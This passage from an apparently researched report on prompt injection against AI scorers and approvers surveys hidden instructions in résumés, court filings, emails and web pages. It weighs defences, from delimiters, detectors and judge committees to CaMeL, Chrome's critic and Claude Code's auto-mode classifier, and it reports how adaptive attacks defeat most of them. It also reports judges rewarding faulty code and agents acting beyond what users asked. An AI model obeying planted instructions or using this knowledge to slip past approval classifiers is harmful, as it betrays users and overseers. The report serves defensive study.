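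Most of this hidden text consists of lists of skills, invented experience, requirements copied from the job advert and similar content, which is not prompt injection in the sense used here. The hidden text was entirely of this kind in 90.5% of the flagged résumés in one dataset and 95.7% in the other. That leaves about 140 résumés with instructions to a model, or one in 1,400 of all the résumés in the two datasets. Applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common, so much of this text was presumably meant for ordinary keyword matching.

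Hidden keywords may also work better than commands. Many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before comparing it with the job. A command fits none of these fields and may be lost at that stage, while an invented skill goes straight into the field that the scorer reads. Zhang and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the applicants were similar and few of them cheated, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

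The detailed results show a peak followed by a fall, although the abstract says the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the dataset with the longer history, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and dropped to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other, the rate fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés still grew because hireEZ received more applications. Instructions made up a larger share of the hidden text in the more recent dataset, which could be an early sign of growth or a difference between the two groups of applicants.

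This evidence doesn't show whether hidden text got anyone an interview. The data included no hiring decisions, and the researchers didn't test the attacks on live systems because they wanted to avoid harming applicants.

### Court filings, emails and payment pages in 2026

In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in court filings, then hid more after the first ones were discovered. *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Schneier, 2026) links to a report by the news site 404 Media that the text asked AI to side with its author. The text may have been aimed at a tool that sorts or checks documents, which would count as a scorer, or at one that only summarises them. A year earlier, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that invisible text could bias a summary, a compliance check or a system that decides which cases need attention.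 Lawyers who tested the idea found that some models flagged the hidden text and others did not.

Two other reports from the second half of the year concern assistants and agents. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that were designed to manipulate people and their AI assistants. An email filter may read the same text without being its target. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes websites, found by Zscaler, with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

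### How common are injections on the web?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. The pages belonged to few sites, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

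Few of these texts were meant for scorers. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense, and thousands more were meant to protect content from automated copying or to expose bots. Only 502 were instructions to give positive reviews, and 48 promoted job candidates. Some of the 502 may have been meant for chatbots that describe a business to customers rather than for scorers. The study has no category for attempts to get past content moderation, though these were one of the three most common kinds in Unit 42's data. The two groups of researchers evidently looked at different parts of the web.

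Instructions to a model were much more common in résumés, at roughly 700 per million, than on web pages. The detection methods differ too much for an exact comparison. A large gap makes sense, though, because applicants know that a screening system will probably read their résumés and that the result matters, while most website owners have no particular scorer to influence.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. On plain text, the small models followed the injected instruction in 24 of 300 runs (8.0%), and the other groups of models did so in between 2.4% and 3.4% of runs. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for pages with their HTML code, and 0.2% for raw server responses.

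Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden from human visitors, so the model is more likely to take it for ordinary content. The low injection success rates for the other formats are partly due to errors, which ended about 20% of runs with HTML and 26% with raw responses, mainly because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

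The models were writing summaries and most of the injections had nothing to do with grading, so the 8% figure doesn't estimate how often such text would sway a scorer. An instruction to produce random numbers is also easy to recognise as foreign to the task, unlike a claim that a product is excellent when the model's task is to rate products.

Google searched the same public archive of web pages and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the increase may have started from a very low base. The news site AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, but Google had described attempts,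 not successful attacks.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported ten injections from live websites, including some with instructions to make payments. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents them mainly as a threat to AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* says that systems that review pages for advertising, search ranking or moderation are also exposed, but this means only that they might read the text. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that the same templates on several sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found heavy reuse, which is consistent with organised tools but could also come from people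 copying each other's text.

### Why a successful attack would be hard to see

A successful attack on a scorer results in what looks like a normal decision. An advertisement runs, a paper gets a favourable review, or a candidate reaches the shortlist. People rarely investigate approvals, so most publicly known cases are ones where someone noticed the injected text.

Different people also hold different parts of the evidence. Researchers who search the web can see the text but not the verdicts of the systems that read it. The operator of an ad checker has the verdicts but may not know that a page contained hidden text, and probably doesn't want to announce a successful attack. Even Zhang and colleagues, who worked with a recruitment company's own data, had no record of the decisions.

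Searches tend to find the crudest attacks. Brown found the preprint by searching for typical injection phrases, and both large web studies began the same way. This method misses unfamiliar wording, and Khodayari and colleagues note that they would also have missed many injections in other languages or in images. A website can also show the text only to AI agents and serve everyone else a clean page. General-purpose detectors also do poorly on hidden keywords. On a test set with 100 manipulated résumés, PromptArmor caught seven and Prompt Guard caught five.

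Some manipulated text contains nothing suspicious. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. The model-written product reviews that did well in laboratory ranking tests would be as hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing.

Even an investigator who has the injected text and the verdict would need to know what the scorer would have decided without that text. If a reviewing model accepts 95% of papers, an acceptance is almost no evidence that a hidden command had any effect. An operator who has kept the original file could remove the text, run the scorer several times on both versions and compare the verdicts. None of the real cases described here includes such a comparison, so the lack of confirmed successes is only weak evidence that the attacks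 fail. The crude wording of most known examples, and the strongest models' resistance to it, are better reasons to think that many of the attacks fail.

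## Which defences make the scorer itself harder to manipulate?

A judge has to read a draft to grade it, so many operators can't keep untrusted text away from their scorers. They can mark the text, clean it, screen it first, reword the judge's instructions, retrain the judge, or add more judges. Papers that propose such defences usually report good results, but they mostly test against attacks that predate the defence.

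### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes hostile texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the scores to propose better texts. One version uses gradients, another trains a language model to write the attacks, and a third has a language model modify the best texts found so far. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

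The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had large computing budgets and often saw useful feedback, such as a detector's confidence score. Someone writing a single forum post has neither, but a seller who can resubmit a listing until it ranks well can learn from each attempt. Most of the tests also involved chatbots and agents, so the exact rates don't apply to judges. Even so, a defence's success against a fixed list of attacks is best treated as an upper limit on the protection it gives.

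### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest defences change only the prompt. A developer can put delimiters around the draft, repeat the grading instructions after it, or tell the judge model to ignore any instructions inside it. These measures work only if the model adheres to them.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested such measures with RobustJudge, a framework covering 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 judge models. In each test, the attacker submits a deliberately poor answer and tries to get it a better result. Eight of the attacks use fixed templates or simple edits, and seven search for effective text. The table gives the defences' results on machine translation, averaged over six language directions. The figure for no defence is calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

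| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal behaviour retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Added warning | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured prompt, reserved markers removed | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Perplexity filter on short windows | 21.7% | 40.0% |
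| Language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |

The last three defences are detectors, so the right-hand column gives the share of harmless answers they accept. For the others, it measures how well the defence preserves the judge's scores on clean answers.

Delimiters, repeated instructions and warnings gave no protection on average. The structured prompt, adapted from a method called StruQ, lowered the attack success rate by 6.5 percentage points from a higher starting rate of 66.3%. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, delimiters and repeated instructions held a benchmark's standard attacks on agents to success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Marking the input adds almost no overhead and may stop crude attacks on some models, so there is little reason to remove it, but an operator shouldn't count on it.

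### Cleaning or paraphrasing

Re-tokenization breaks words into different tokens from the ones the model would normally receive, which can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens. It had the lowest attack success rate in RobustJudge, but it retained less than a third of the judge's normal scoring. That makes the judge of little use, because it can no longer grade good translations properly.

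Paraphrasing has a similar aim. Another model rewrites the draft before the judge reads it, which should destroy odd strings and forged labels. In the ranking experiments by Yu and colleagues, paraphrasing blocked most attacks but pushed some honest items out of the top three. It also means that a judge meant to assess clarity or tone will partly assess the paraphraser's writing. The paraphraser reads the hostile text too, so an attacker can aim instructions at it. An argument that persuades the judge through its meaning should also survive an accurate paraphrase.

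Narrower cleaning, such as removing special symbols and labels, does less damage, but the AdvJudge-Zero tests showed that it helps only some judges.

### Detecting injections first

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of detector against JudgeDeceiver. Known-answer detection gives a model a simple task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret word, followed by the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from the task. Perplexity detection flags improbable text, and a windowed version checks short stretches so that a strange passage is easier to detect within a long, normal answer.

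The detectors' false-negative rates ranged from 40% to 100%, although a summary table in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues gives a minimum of 70%. JudgeDeceiver's attacks were hard for the perplexity detectors to catch because its optimiser penalises improbable text. Perplexity detection did better against the short phrases that Raina and colleagues found without such a penalty. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.70 and 0.82.

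Later detectors use trained classifiers, but they have also failed against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search that received the detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. DataSentinel, a trained form of known-answer detection, had near-zero false negatives in its original tests, but an adaptive attack bypassed it in every case. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless ones.

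False positives matter even when attackers don't adapt to the defence. The language-model detector in RobustJudge cut attack success from 59.7% to 27.3%, but it rejected a third of harmless answers. If one answer in 100 contains an attack, this detector rejects about 100 harmless answers for every successful attack it prevents. Li and colleagues say it has the best balance of the eight defences, based on the average of the attack success rate and the loss of normal behaviour, where lower is better. The detector scores 30.3%, but having no defence would score 29.9%. Weighting the two rates equally is arbitrary, and an operator who expects many attacks might still prefer the detector, but the result doesn't support using it everywhere. Sending flagged answers to a person instead of rejecting them would reduce the harm, but it would take up that person's time.

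When the judge has a reference answer, an operator can have it grade the same submission twice, once against the true reference and once against a deliberately false one. A submission that passes both times is suspicious, because the judge evidently isn't comparing it with the reference. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this check detects attacks much better, with little loss of performance on recent models.

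Judging each text against both the true reference and a false one can expose hostile text that gets approval regardless of the reference. The text escapes detection only if the judge approves it against the true reference and rejects it against the false one. If it gets approval with probability p in each case and the two verdicts are independent, it escapes with probability p(1 − p), which never exceeds 25% and is zero for text that always gets approval. An adaptive attacker would need text that works with the true reference but not with a false one, which is difficult without knowing the true answer. The check needs a second call to the judge, and it doesn't apply to drafts that have no reference answer.

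### Changing the judge's template

The wording of the judge's prompt can matter more than a defence added to it. Li and colleagues compared three common templates on translation, using four small judges and three handwritten attacks. They then searched for a better template by changing one component at a time, such as the judge's role, the grading criteria or the required explanation. The table shows how often each judge preferred the poor translation to the reference, averaged over the three attacks. These rates include any mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

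| Judge | Plain template | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 1% | 43% | 1% |

Al Masoud and colleagues' summary, which lists 12 judge models instead of 13, puts the effect of the template at up to 40 percentage points, but the later results include larger shifts. Under an attack that makes it appear the judge has already finished its task, Llama-3.1-8B chose the poor translation 73% of the time with the Google Vertex template and never with Arena-Hard. The same attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 38% of the time with the plain template and 96% with Arena-Hard. An operator therefore can't choose a safe template without testing it on the judge in use.

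The optimised template worked well on three of the judges, even though the search used only one attack, one language direction and OpenChat-3.5. The paper says that it consistently outperforms the existing templates, but two of the original templates did better on OpenChat-3.5 itself. Rewording a template adds few or no extra calls, so the search is worth trying. The improvement may not last, because an attacker who learns the new wording, or can observe the scores it produces, can search for text that defeats it, and RobustJudge didn't test attackers who knew the defence.

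### A commercial judge under attack

Li and colleagues also tested two versions of PAI-Judge, a grading service on Alibaba's cloud platform. They could see the scores but not the prompts, models or defences behind them. Five handwritten attacks and one automated attack barely changed the scores of the answer they examined. A further search, guided by the scores, didn't reliably raise them either.

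When the researchers added long, irrelevant text to the optimised answer without fixing its errors, the standard version's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the text. The Plus version's score ranged from about 1 to 8. An attacker would therefore need to see the scores to find a length that helped.

This test used a single answer, so it doesn't show how often the service fails. It does suggest limiting the length of submissions and testing the judge with harmless padding. The padding contained no instructions, so a detector that looks for commands would have missed it.

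### Training on attacks

A developer can also add hostile examples with the correct verdicts to the judge's training data. AdvJudge-Zero and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* showed that this can work very well against the kinds of text included in that data, but that results vary on other kinds.

Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that train a model on attacks. Against Meta SecAlign, which protects agents, attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded 2% of the time, but their adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The original StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks teaches a model to resist those particular attacks. In image recognition, training on attacks gave meaningful robustness only when the developer kept generating new ones against the current model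 as it trained, and then only against the kinds of attack included. Doing this for a judge would take far more computation than adding a few thousand examples once.

Training a model to be a better judge doesn't solve the problem either. In RobustJudge, attacks succeeded about 76% of the time on average against both general-purpose models and models trained for judging. When a judge grades a single answer, RobustJudge counts any undeserved rise in score as a success. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time but raised its scores by an average of about 1.2 points out of 10, which would change the decision only for borderline answers.

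### Using several judges

An operator might use three judges instead of one and follow the majority. Suppose an attack fools each judge 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, exactly two fail in 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9% of cases and all three fail in 0.3³ = 2.7%, so the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. If the judges always fail together, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single judge.

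Real committees fall between fully independent judges and identical ones. In a simple model, three judges who are each wrong 30% of the time act as a single judge in a share c of cases and independently in the rest. The correlation between their errors is then c, and the majority is wrong in 30c + 21.6(1 − c) percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, that is 26.3%. Voting can also make things worse. If an attack fools each independent judge 60% of the time, it fools the majority 64.8% of the time.

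In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) found that committees of different models lowered attack success by 20 to 47 percentage points compared with individual models. They tested five models on four tasks, with 50 prompts per condition. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports a larger reduction for seven models, from 73.8% to 19.3%.

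Those two figures compare the committee with Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge in the study. Al Masoud and colleagues report average attack success rates of 27% to 44% against the strongest judges tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Part of the committee's advantage may therefore come from adding better judges, which an operator could get more cheaply by replacing the weak one. The most useful comparison would be between a committee and its best member when an attacker has optimised the text against each.

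Studies of ordinary mistakes give reasons to expect less from committees. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the logical relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others.

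Judge models from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so more diverse judges help only if they are also accurate enough.

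Attacks could make the models' errors more or less correlated, but neither of these two studies included any. Text optimised against one model may fail on the others, while a persuasive false answer may fool them all. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced such answers by training a small model to give answers it would itself approve on school-level maths problems, without working through them. After training, the model approved 94% of its answers, although only about 20% were correct.

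Zhou then gave the answers to a panel of judges from three model families and required all three to approve. The panel still approved 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. When Zhou trained the model against the whole panel, the panel's approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in training, also became easier to fool. These results show that an attacker who can optimise against a panel may find errors that its judges share, although the answers contained no injected instructions.

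The voting rule also determines which attacks a committee resists. If all three judges must approve and an attack fools each one independently 30% of the time, hostile text is approved in 2.7% of cases. But an attacker who wants a good draft rejected needs to fool just one judge, which happens in 65.7% of cases. A majority vote is equally resistant to both attacks. Either rule triples the number of calls, unless the operator uses the committee only for decisions where an error would be serious.

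### Solving the task before judging

The most effective change in Zhou's tests was to make the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison. The false-positive rate on wrong answers was 1.2% with this change, compared with 71.9% when the judge was told to recompute the solution while looking at the candidate's answer.

If the judge reaches its answer independently of the candidate's and approves only an exact match, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If it solves a share s of the relevant problems, its false-positive rate is therefore at most 1 − s. Zhou's judge solved 93%, which gives a limit of 7%. Its actual rate was 71.9%, so the candidate's answer must have influenced the judge that "recomputed" the solution.

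Zhou's 1.2% result came from a judge that could see the candidate's answer throughout. That would be risky under prompt injection, because the candidate's answer could also include hostile instructions for what the judge should write as its own. A safer version shows the judge only the question until it has committed to an answer. In Zhou's tests, this version had a false-positive rate of about 1% and still approved 97% of correct answers.

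*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, September 2026) examined whether developers use this method and what happens when they do. None of the 24 relevant default configurations from eight popular evaluation frameworks used it. Nine asked the judge to work through the problem with the candidate already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's tests.

In Gozel's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks. Half of each solution's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 acting as judge, and the best solutions served as examples for the next round. Hidden tests measured whether the code was correct. Two of the tasks were too easy for a gap to appear between the scores and the hidden test results. The table shows how many of the 96 solutions in each run scored high but failed the hidden tests on the other two tasks.

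| Task | Standard judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging number intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading time durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the standard judge found the faulty line, described what it did and praised it. The commit-first judge wrote a correct solution and stopped approving the fault. On the duration task, the commit-first judge's own solution was wrong, so it rewarded code with the same mistake. In one run, the solutions it graded ended up passing 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's own solution.

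Gozel recommends testing in advance whether the judge can solve the task, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the poor result on that task. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts. If that is its true success rate, the chance of committing to a correct solution in both runs was about one in nine, so the perfect result on that task may be partly luck. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and even as a standard judge it overrated only four of 96 solutions. The experiment was small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the data and most of the test materials are public.

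Neither Zhou nor Gozel tested injected instructions. When answers are numbers, ordinary software can compare them, so the judge doesn't have to read the candidate's text. Comparing code or prose usually requires a model to read both versions, which gives an injection another chance to work.

Many grading tasks also have no single correct answer for a judge to commit to, but the judge can instead write its grading criteria before it sees any answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that this made verdicts more consistent across different pairs of answers, but didn't examine attacks. The support assistant's judge could combine the two methods. It could take the official phone number from the company's records before reading the draft, have software compare it with the number in the draft, and use written criteria only for matters such as tone and completeness.

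## When can a scorer be kept away from untrusted text?

Operators can isolate many scorers of actions, so that untrusted text never reaches them or reaches them only in a restricted form. To decide whether an agent should delete a folder or pay a refund, for example, an action approver may need only the request and the proposed action, not the web pages or files the agent read in between. Judges of draft replies, rerankers and output guards can be partly isolated at most, because they have to read the text they assess.

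Which text counts as untrusted depends on the system. A coding agent works for the developer who types the instructions, so its approver can trust the developer's messages. A customer using the router company's support assistant may be trying to get an undeserved refund, so an isolated refund approver would read the order record and the proposed amount, but not the forum posts or the customer's account of what happened.

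### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, such as sending email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system takes the following steps.

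1. The privileged model asks the controller for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it and stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged model sees only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of whatever the placeholder holds. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model and stores the summary under another placeholder.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display that placeholder, and the controller shows the user the summary.

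An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but never reaches the model that can send or delete messages. Willison makes one exception, allowing the quarantined model to pass on a result that software can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

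### CaMeL's rules for each action

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so text planted in the notes could replace it with an attacker's. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker, even though it never read the planted text. Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

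In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any outside data. An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values derive from others, so an address extracted from untrusted notes counts as untrusted too. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". For Bob's document, the policy could allow a known address and require the user's approval for any other.

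The policy acts as an action approver, but it consists of rules, so an attacker has no model to persuade. Planted text can change the address but can't remove the tag that marks it as untrusted. However, someone has to write and maintain the rules, and if the rules refer too many decisions to the user, the user may start approving everything. CaMeL also can't ensure that a summary of a hostile document is accurate.

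Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. The first queried a database that contained hostile text. The second summarised the result and included the summary in its instruction to the third, which could send messages. The third treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and sent private data to an outside address.

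One paper proposes carrying instructions and data between agents in separate channels. On its benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The few attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent matter for anyone designing an isolated scorer, because a field labelled as the user's request may contain text from another source.

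### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google uses a model called the User Alignment Critic, rather than a set of rules, to approve the actions of Chrome's browsing agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the critic and credits the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the shop's page, then proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the cart.
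2. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. It decides whether the action serves the user's goal.
3. If the critic approves, the browser carries out the action. If it vetoes the action, the planning model receives feedback and makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

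Other checks limit the damage if the critic makes a mistake. A gating function, which also sees no untrusted web content, decides which websites are relevant to the task, and the agent can't use the others. Ordinary software restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data to an attacker. The agent is also meant to get the user's permission before it makes a payment or sends a message.

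*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same metadata-only design in August 2026, when it was part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Neither article gives the critic's error rates, so the case for the critic is based on its design rather than measured results.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for approval before doing either, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

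For each action the agent proposes, the system works as follows.

1. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through. These include reading files and editing files inside the project, where version control lets the developer review the changes. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.
2. The software assembles the classifier's input from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose and all tool results, including the contents of files and web pages.
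3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to err towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier reads the same input again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict.
5. An allowed action runs. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

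Removing the tool results keeps planted text away from the classifier. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction for the agent to upload the project's secret settings to an outside address. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the upload. Removing the agent's prose keeps the agent's arguments for its own action away from the classifier.

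The classifier also loses some useful information. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job identifier the agent found in a query from one it invented.

Delegation causes the same problem as in the three-agent experiment. When the agent hands work to a subagent, its instruction appears to the subagent's classifier as a user message. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handover, when it can still detect that the agent chose the task. Another check reviews the subagent's actions before its results go back to the agent.

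### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | Quick decision alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

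The reasoning stage removes most false positives but also allows some dangerous actions that the quick decision would have blocked. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

The 17% figure corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which is too few for a precise estimate. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% confidence interval,

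(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

gives a range from 9% to 30%. The same calculation for the 1,000 synthetic cases gives 4.4% to 7.3%. These ranges cover only chance variation. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

None of the three tests measures prompt injection against the classifier. The real actions came from ordinary work. The synthetic ones were dangerous commands, many of them disguised, but none included text written to change the classifier's verdict.

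*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 harder requests, also without injections. The requests had a clear aim but left the target, the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. It does show that the rate can vary greatly with the type of work, and that isolating a classifier doesn't help with actions that bypass it.

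### Auto mode compared with human approvers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester received an approval request that showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

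Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode stopped by itself. The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake would not have damaged anything of their own. The comparison is therefore good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving requests out of habit, but weaker evidence that it is safer than a developer carefully checking a change to a live system. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests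 for approval, but pointed out that it missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

Those results come from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with the permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop. That rate amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The attacks were also designed to mislead the agent, not the classifier. And because repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% for attacks of this kind.

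Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find dangerous actions that the classifier would allow. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The added context restored some of the information that isolation had removed, but software now collects the facts the classifier needs instead of passing on everything the agent read.

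*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher publicly demonstrated attacks on Claude Code in auto mode in August 2026, and that they worked in most of a small number of runs.

### What an isolated approver still reads

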